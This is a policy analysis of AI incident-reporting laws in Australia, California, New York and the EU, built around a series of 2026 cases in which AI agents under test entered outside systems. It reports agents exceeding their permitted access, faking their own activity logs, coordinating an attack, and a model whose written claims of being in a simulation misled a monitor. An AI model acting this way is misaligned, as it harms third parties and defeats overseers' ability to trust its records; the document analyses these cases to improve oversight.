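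### Whether a month of checking was necessary

OpenAI told the Australian government that it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. It had some reason to be careful, because its search covered billions of evaluation and training runs and a false alarm to a foreign government would have been embarrassing. But Services Australia took only four days to confirm the weakness after its staff found the email, though they had OpenAI's description to guide them. Anthropic notified the organizations it could reach three days after identifying its incidents.

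Anthropic later said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. In July it had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It argued that Claude had sincerely believed the real internet was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way that favored continuing the task, and that they had acted recklessly. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

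The victims most urgently needed to know that someone had entered their systems and roughly when, and those parts of the July account did not depend on this interpretation. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would have served the three organizations just as well. The same approach would have worked in Australia, where OpenAI could have sent a brief notice in August and spent the next month investigating.

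By September 18, OpenAI had publicly promised deadlines for publishing incidents. According to a ministerial staffer's summary of news reports, these were six business days for incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. Counted from August 12, the deadlines would have fallen on August 20 and August 28. However, the summary gives no starting point, and the promise means little if the six days begin only when OpenAI decides that an incident is ready.

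### Who found each incident

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, in which the agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It published an account on July 16, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's report of that statement gives no dates.

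None of the other victims in the table is known to have raised the alarm. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had detected nothing. The Philadelphia police received the false tip directly, but their website's filter marked it as spam, so no investigator saw it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

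Most of the later discoveries can be traced to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records in response. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found the three incidents. After the attack, OpenAI started a similar search, which turned up the Medicare case. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set of runs that its first search had left out, and found the January incident among them. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A continuing review that moved on to less serious cases turned up the visa applications and the police tip.

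At least five of the seven incidents in the table were discovered because of one event and the searches that followed it, and there is no sign that a periodic report revealed any of the seven. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, or OpenAI had saved its disclosure for a quarterly report, Anthropic might have started looking months later. Besides informing the victim and the regulator, event-driven notices can help other developers learn what to look for. A notice kept confidential between one company and one government loses much of this benefit.

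Members of Congress have asked Anthropic why it did not find the problem sooner. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they ask whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The lawmakers first raised the question in August and say Anthropic's response did not address it. Anthropic had conceded in July that real-time monitoring of the tests, or a more thorough review of the logs, could have revealed the problem earlier.

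### What a quarterly report would have changed

A quarterly report can include only what the developer has found. With the same 30 days of preparation as for the 2025 failures, OpenAI's report for April to June would have been due on July 30. The agent entered the Medicare portal on June 19, within that quarter, but the earliest evidence that OpenAI knew of it is from August 12. OpenAI probably did not know about the break-in when the July report was due, and would have left it out for that reason. The next report, due on October 30, would have reached the government 133 days after the break-in and 50 days after the actual email.

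Anthropic's January incident would have been missing from the reports due on April 30 and July 30. The incidents involving the three organizations are a borderline case, because Anthropic found them on July 24, after the quarter had ended but before the report was due. Their inclusion in that report would have depended on whether the rules required developers to add late discoveries. The false police tip would have reached the regulator on October 30 instead of October 7.

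A quarterly duty could have helped only by making the developer search its records. Suppose that a developer searches every T days, that each search takes s days, and that each one has an independent probability p of finding a given incident. The average detection delay is then

T/2 + s + T(1 − p)/p.

The last term is the time lost when a search misses an incident. Anthropic's first search took about a day and found three of the four incidents now known, which suggests s = 1 and p = 0.75. With these values, quarterly searches (T = 91) would give an average delay of about 77 days, and weekly searches (T = 7) a delay of about 7 days.

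Quarterly searches would have greatly shortened the delay of at least 182 days in the January incident. They would not have helped much with the Medicare break-in or the Philadelphia tip, which took at most 54 days and 72 days to find, because the search that followed the Hugging Face attack happened to come fairly soon after them. Weekly searches would probably have shortened the delay in every case except Hugging Face, where it was only nine days.

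The assumption that each search is independent is optimistic. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out transcripts from runs that the company did not know had internet access, so repeating it would have missed the incident again. A developer should therefore report which records it searched, which it left out and why. Otherwise an overseer can't tell whether a search found nothing because there were no incidents or because it was incomplete.

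Cost is a weaker objection to frequent searches than it might seem. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic did not publish what the search cost, but a weekly search would only need to cover that week's records.

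Monitoring during the tests would be faster still. Anthropic tried its new live monitors on the behavior from these incidents and found that they caught it reliably. Anthropic already understood these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle something new.

### Logs that agents can alter

All of these searches depend on accurate records. Mission Local reports that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

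Records that agents can alter are weak evidence of what the agents did, and especially weak evidence that nothing happened, since an agent might have removed the signs that a search looks for. A count of unauthorized actions drawn from such records could easily be too low. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping logs where agents can't access them, and an overseer can compare the logs with records that someone else holds. Services Australia made this kind of comparison when its staff checked the agency's own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described.

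Even an unaltered record can mislead if the agent wrote it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A record of the model's actions, such as which outside addresses it contacted, does not depend on the model's explanation.

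METR also limited its investigation at OpenAI's request. It covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May, and it did not examine how well OpenAI had investigated and handled the problem. As a result, no independent party has checked when OpenAI learned of each development, and both delays depend on those dates. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

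### Australia's review and its plan for a regulator

Few of these incidents appear to have triggered a legal duty to notify anyone about an AI failure. A California official said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold in the state's law. The White House began demanding immediate disclosure only in October, after Anthropic had reported the visa applications. Australia has done the most to turn its own experience into a proposal.

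On November 10, 2026, the Australian government published the recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident, led by the prime minister's department. The government accepted all 18. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting, within set times, of misaligned behavior and of cyber incidents that involve agents. It also recommends exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

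On the same day, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers operating in Australia. They would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

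The announcement gives no start date or penalty amounts, and it does not define frontier developers, notifiable incidents or "rapidly". The Medicare case suggests that two of these definitions will matter a great deal.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends partly on when the clock starts. With a three-day limit starting at discovery, OpenAI's notice would have been due by August 15. If the three days started when the company finished its own validation, its September 10 email might have been on time, in which case the law would not have shortened a delay that the prime minister called far too long.

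The definition of an incident is just as important. Services Australia rated the break-in as low in impact, and the deputy prime minister called its impact relatively minor. A law that covers only serious harm could therefore exclude the case that led to it. A broader definition would include the break-in, but it would also cover events like the visa applications, and the regulator would have to handle many more notices. The law could define incidents by what the agent did, such as entering a system without permission, and use severity only to set how quickly the developer has to report.

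The government also has to decide how companies may be punished for what they report. According to UA.News, the review recommends considering a separate criminal offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. By contrast, a parliamentary committee had recommended giving companies more protection by expanding "limited use" rules. These rules restrict how the government, in enforcement action against a company, can use information the company volunteered. The November announcement did not mention them.

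Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that a candid report of what failed and when the company knew helps prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a prosecutor. Without some protection, a developer has a reason to keep its first notice vague, but too much protection would make it hard to punish a company that had ignored warnings for months. Protecting the contents of prompt reports while penalizing late ones would be a reasonable compromise, though it would still depend on the developer's own record of when it discovered the incident.

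## California and New York: quarterly summaries and incident deadlines

California already has a law like the one Australia is planning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It combines periodic reports on internal use with event-driven notices of serious incidents. But state officials said OpenAI had no duty under the law to report the attack on Hugging Face.

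### What developers owe, and when

The California law *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who | When | Recipient |
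|---|---|---|---|
| Review the company's safety framework | Large developers | At least once a year | Public, if the framework changes |
| Publish a material change to the framework | Large developers | Within 30 days | Public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers (large ones give more detail) | By the time of release | Public |
| Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
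| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The 24-hour notice does not have to go to Cal OES, and the act does not require the authority that receives it to pass it on.

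The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under it if they don't.

### The quarterly summary

The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

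The law does not say which metrics a summary should contain. Delaney and colleagues note that developers have significant discretion over the contents. Several researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap.

The law also doesn't specify how often developers must assess the risk. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that makes one assessment a year has only one to summarize. The text does not clearly require the developer to tell Cal OES in the other three quarters that there is nothing new. If Cal OES receives nothing, it therefore can't tell whether the developer broke the law or made no assessment.

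A developer's own framework can fill part of this gap. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage risks from internal use, and then follow what they publish. A company that promises monthly assessments, for example, must carry them out. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for these plans, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

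The developer can also choose any reasonable schedule. It must tell Cal OES the schedule in writing, but the law does not require Cal OES to approve it. Reporting every six months instead of every three would raise the average wait for a summary from about 45 days to about 91.

The quarterly summary is the only scheduled report the state receives on the risks of a model that stays inside the company. Transparency reports are due when a developer deploys a model, which California law defines as making it available to a third party.

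The law gives Cal OES few instructions for handling the summaries. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It also omits the summaries from the annual public account of incidents and from the list of reports that Cal OES may forward to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments replaced a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models with these confidential summaries.

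Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is more favorable, describing the framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as "a continuous feedback loop". They could work that way, but only if someone at Cal OES reads the summaries and asks questions about them. The law gives the summaries some force by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer therefore takes a legal risk by hiding a bad result, but not by accurately summarizing a superficial assessment.

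### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report an event within 15 days if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
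4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit this behavior does not count.

Sidhu and colleagues observe that only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. Under this definition, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The second description appears to require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, because the law defines catastrophic risk that way.

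This narrowness was deliberate. The Assembly committee's analysis lists a late amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The whistleblower protection section has a slightly broader definition, which also counts unauthorized access to weights that leads to property damage, but that definition does not apply to the developer's own duty to report.

The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". It is usually clear when a company learns of a death. With deception, the company has to judge whether the model's behavior demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it finished that analysis, so the 15 days would start only then.

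Cal OES's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require the form to include the date the developer discovered the incident. Without that date, Cal OES cannot check whether the developer met the deadline, or distinguish a delay in detecting the incident from a delay in reporting it. Cal OES could fix this by adding a field for the discovery date.

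### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

On August 10, 2026, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

This seems right for three of the four categories. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and none has been reported. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, but nobody has claimed damage anywhere near $1 billion.

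The deception category is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. Whether the exception for evaluations applies depends on what "this behavior" means. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, the exception does not apply. On a looser reading, the exception would cover anything a hacking test might be expected to provoke.

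The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no test for this. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on an outside company, which is some evidence of such an increase, but a lawyer could reasonably argue either side.

Snow spoke about two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the logs. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the law, but it doesn't settle whether faked logs brought this incident within the deception category.

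The next quarterly summary might not have covered the breach. SB 53 does not define internal use, and a developer could argue that a model undergoing a test is not in use. Even if testing counts as internal use, the summary would include the breach only if the developer had made an assessment that took it into account.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual third-party audits.

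### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it heavily. An earlier version covered safety incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident instead. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore raise the same questions in New York.

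Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state also replaced its definition of a large developer, which had relied on computing power, with one based on revenue. New York still differs from California in several ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred |
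| Quarterly summaries | Developer may specify another reasonable schedule | Another schedule needs the regulator's agreement |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

The law firm Davis Polk makes the point about schedules, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the penalty for repeat violations. Requiring the regulator's agreement is a clear improvement because a developer can't move itself to a slower schedule just by sending a letter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York will also charge developers for the cost of oversight. The new office has to set up the reporting channels, so its forms and any rules it issues will determine much of what developers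 send.

New York's 72-hour deadline may give a company more time than California's 15-day deadline. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, starts the clock when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred. A company that took 20 days to reach that conclusion would have to notify New York by day 23, but California's deadline would have passed on day 15 if discovery means first learning of the event. On that reading, New York's deadline comes first only if the company decides in fewer than 12 days.

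The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a 72-hour limit that runs from a determination and an alternative 72-hour limit. If the alternative starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, deliberate delay would be much harder.

The agent incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of what these deadlines could achieve. The next table assumes that both laws were in force, that both states' definitions covered the incidents, and that both deadlines ran from discovery. The last column shows when the victims or the public actually learned of each incident.

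| Incident | Discovery | California's deadline | New York's deadline | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 | July 23 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, three organizations | July 24 | August 8 | July 27 | July 27 (two victims), July 30 (public) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | By August 12 | August 27 | August 15 | September 10 |
| Anthropic, visa applications | Late September | October 6 to 15 | September 24 to October 3 | October 8 |
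| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | September 28 | October 13 | October 1 | October 7 |

California's 15-day deadline would have made a clear difference only in the Medicare case, where notice would have come 14 days earlier. It might also have brought notice about the visa applications forward by up to two days. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, notice would have come 26 days earlier for Medicare, 6 days earlier for Philadelphia and between 5 and 14 days earlier for the visa applications. Neither deadline would have shortened the detection delays.

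### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is a slow way to learn about a particular failure, because an average of six months passes before the auditor starts.

Audits are more useful for checking whether the faster reports are true. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor with access to a developer's records could compare each quarterly summary with the assessment behind it and look for incidents the company found but decided not to report. New York considered third-party audits but left them out of the final act.

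### Proposals to widen the law

On August 22, 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asks the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

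This addresses slow detection, the larger of the two delays in 2026. But the passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring and doesn't mention a new duty to report. If California adopted only that, OpenAI would have to watch for more attacks like the one on Hugging Face but might still not have to report them to the state. The definition probably also wouldn't cover the false police tip, because it compromised nobody's confidential information.

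Several outlets presented the proposal as a reversal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed. Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* calls the new position a change of emphasis, because in its August 2025 letter to Newsom OpenAI warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but never named SB 53.

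In September, the AI policy research organization GovAI published a broader set of proposals in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara. Kara notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and AI firms' own disclosures. The brief recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

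In California, the first of these changes would matter more. The existing definition excludes evaluations only in the deception category, and only when they were designed to elicit deception. If a model escaped control during a test and someone died as a result, the developer would already have to report it. Most of the 2026 incidents fall outside the law because nobody was hurt, and adding the words "training and evaluation" would not change that.

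GovAI also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and governments would check that they had done so and share the lessons with other companies.

To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses. Kolt and colleagues proposed this kind of liability protection in 2024. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. Cal OES may share reports with other state agencies. The attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the act, has already announced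 an investigation into the OpenAI attack.

### The case for a narrow law

Defenders of SB 53 can argue that it works because it requires little. Cal OES must review every incident report from developers, and it can give each one proper attention only if there are few. A narrow definition of an incident also spares companies from reporting every odd test result.

There is also a political argument against widening California's definition. Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, whereas SB 53 passed with the support of Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society and safety groups. New York then adopted much of SB 53's text, and amended its own law partly to bring the two states' laws closer together. If California now widened its definition alone, companies would have to apply different tests to the same event in the two states.

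The political argument is fairly strong, though it is more about what a legislature will pass than what an overseer needs to know. Whether the volume of notices would be a problem depends on what the state adds to the definition. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found only four intrusions into outside organizations' systems. If developers had to report every such intrusion, Cal OES would probably receive a few notices a year at the 2026 rate, which even a small office could manage.

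Near misses could be far more numerous. At the rate in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise (10 of 122 runs, under conditions that made unauthorized action unusually easy), a developer that ran such a test 5,000 times would have about 410 runs to report. Individual notices would be a poor way to report so many. California could instead require immediate notice only when an agent enters an outsider's system, and require the quarterly summary to include the number of contained attempts and the number of runs. This would also give the summary at least one named metric.

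### What has been filed so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal that accepts both incident reports and periodic summaries. A large developer on the default schedule should have had about three summaries to send by October 2026, if it assessed its internal risks every quarter. The public cannot check whether it sent them, because the law exempts both kinds of filing from public records requests.

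Legislators seem to know little more. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report.

The first official figures should come from an annual report that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor beginning January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed that due date and showed no early filing. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. It does not have to cover the quarterly summaries.

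The count may well be zero, but that would not prove that nothing serious had happened. Cal OES could make the count more informative by also publishing how many large developers sent summaries and what schedules they chose. This would reveal little about any one company.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step", but finds that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. It argues that decisions about how detailed the frameworks should be and how to triage incident information will shape the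 state's approach for years.

This arrangement relies much more on trust than on checking. The act gives Cal OES no explicit power to inspect a model or demand the assessment behind a summary. One of the report's writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, which gives them inside knowledge of the subject but also means they are not entirely detached from it.

Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act provides for a yearly review, also starting by January 1, 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to act on their own initiative to address the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

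## The European Union: model reports renewed on a schedule and after changes

The European Union collects more documents about each frontier model than California or New York does, and ties most of them to changes in the model. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

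The Act sets few deadlines for these companies, and a voluntary code sets the rest. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can meet its duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

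### What a developer files before anything goes wrong

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after the company learns that it will |
| Safety framework (the company's general plan for managing risk) | Final version within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is failing |
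| Model Report | By the day of release |
| Update when the case for the model's safety is materially undermined | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Update for a deliberate change to the model that has the same effect | Finished before the change reaches the market |
| Renewal for the company's most capable models | At least every six months |

The first deadline comes from Article 52 of the Act, and the others come from the Code. The first can start when the company learns that a model will pass the threshold, so the AI Office may hear of a model during training. The company must also give the AI Office its framework, and any update to it or to a Model Report, within five business days of the final version.

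The main document, the Model Report, explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and lists the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The AI Office can therefore see some of the evidence behind a score, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary with no required metrics.

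The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. This gives the AI Office some advance notice of changes.

A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the argument that the risks are acceptable, but it can omit the full evaluation results.

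### Updates and the six-month renewal

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include new capabilities, new tools, new uses, better testing methods, and the occurrence of a condition the company listed in advance. Listing conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, although the company chooses the conditions itself.

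Serious incidents and near misses can also be grounds for updating a Model Report, even if they involve a similar model from another developer. On a natural reading, the attack on Hugging Face should have led every signatory with a comparable model to ask whether its own Model Report was still sound. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily when it began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

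Before a company makes a deliberate change that would undermine its existing argument, such as giving customers a new tool, it must repeat the risk assessment and finish the update. But it has five business days after finalizing the update to send it, so the AI Office could receive the assessment several days after customers start using the tool. The office therefore can't count on having time to object before the release.

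This depends on the company's own judgment of what is material. If the Code had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its GPT-4o update materially changed the model's tendencies. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and flattery that encourages impulsive behavior could arguably count. But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and had no test for sycophancy, so it would probably have concluded that the old report was good enough.

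The six-month renewal is the backstop, and it comes half as often as California's quarterly summary. A company can skip the renewal in any of three cases:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

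A company must update its report only after a material change, but it loses the first exemption from renewal after any change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools. A company that makes twenty small changes, none of them material, would still have to renew its report unless another exemption applied. Delaney and colleagues wanted a quarterly report for the same reason.

The second exemption is riskier. Once the newer model is out, the older one may no longer be among the company's most capable, so its report may never need renewing, even if millions of people still use the model. The company would still have to update the report if something material changed.

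The Model Report and its renewal don't cover models that a company only uses internally, because both depend on the company placing the model on the market. The framework has to take such models into account, but it is a general plan and doesn't contain their test results. California's quarterly summary is less detailed than a Model Report, but it covers internal use.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

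Article 55 of the Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into four deadlines.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
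| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A power failure has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because infrastructure failures and cyberattacks can spread, and an early warning lets authorities limit the damage. Linking a death to a chatbot may also take longer.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, even if the company isn't certain. This is much stricter than a deadline that starts with a formal determination, as New York's may. But it doesn't address slow detection, and the Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances".

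While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

The EU rules set no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A company includes them in an incident report if its monitoring finds a pattern that seems connected to the incident. GovAI points out that the rules also don't require an independent investigation of an incident.

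### Why the first report can be incomplete

After discovering an incident, a company can report it quickly or wait until it understands what happened. OpenAI waited after the Medicare break-in, while Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins quickly and later had to correct its explanation.

Under the Code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The root-cause analysis takes longer, so the company can include it in a later report. If the company doesn't know something yet, it records what is missing and adds it later.

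Anthropic, for example, found the incidents on July 24, so its first report would have been due on July 29. If it had considered the incidents resolved when it published its account on July 30, the final report would have been due on September 28, after Anthropic had made its correction. The AI Office would have known about the break-ins in July without having to rely on the early explanation.

The Act already lets a different group of companies report in stages. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, can send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

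An early report also creates legal risk for the company, since it may contain mistakes or reveal failures. The Code's signatories recognize that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission takes the same position. This should make companies somewhat more willing to report early, but it is weaker than the safe harbor GovAI proposes, because the company could still be penalized.

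The first report could still be shorter. Two days is little time to reconstruct a chain of events, and a company's lawyers may want to check every line. An authority could begin responding if it knew only the victim, the time and the model.

### An example: a new tool, then a break-in

Suppose a company that has signed the Code learns on January 4, 2027, that a model in training will pass the threshold. It notifies the Commission on January 18 and releases the model on March 1. It finalizes the updated Model Report on May 28, and on June 1 it gives the model a tool for logging in to remote computers.

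On June 9 the model uses the tool to break into another company's server. The developer discovers this on June 16, sends its first incident report on June 21, and considers the incident resolved on August 20.

| Document | Latest date | How the date arises |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the threshold | January 18 | Two weeks after January 4 |
| Final framework | February 15 | Four weeks after the notice, and also two weeks before release |
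| Framework sent to the AI Office | February 22 | Five business days later |
| Model Report | March 1 | Day of release |
| Updated Model Report finished | Before June 1 | The tool is a deliberate change |
| Updated Model Report sent | June 4 | Five business days after May 28 |
| First incident report | June 21 | Five days after June 16 |
| Intermediate incident reports | July 19 and August 16 | Every four weeks |
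| Model Report update after the break-in | No fixed date | "Reasonable" time, then five business days |
| Final incident report | October 19 | 60 days after August 20 |
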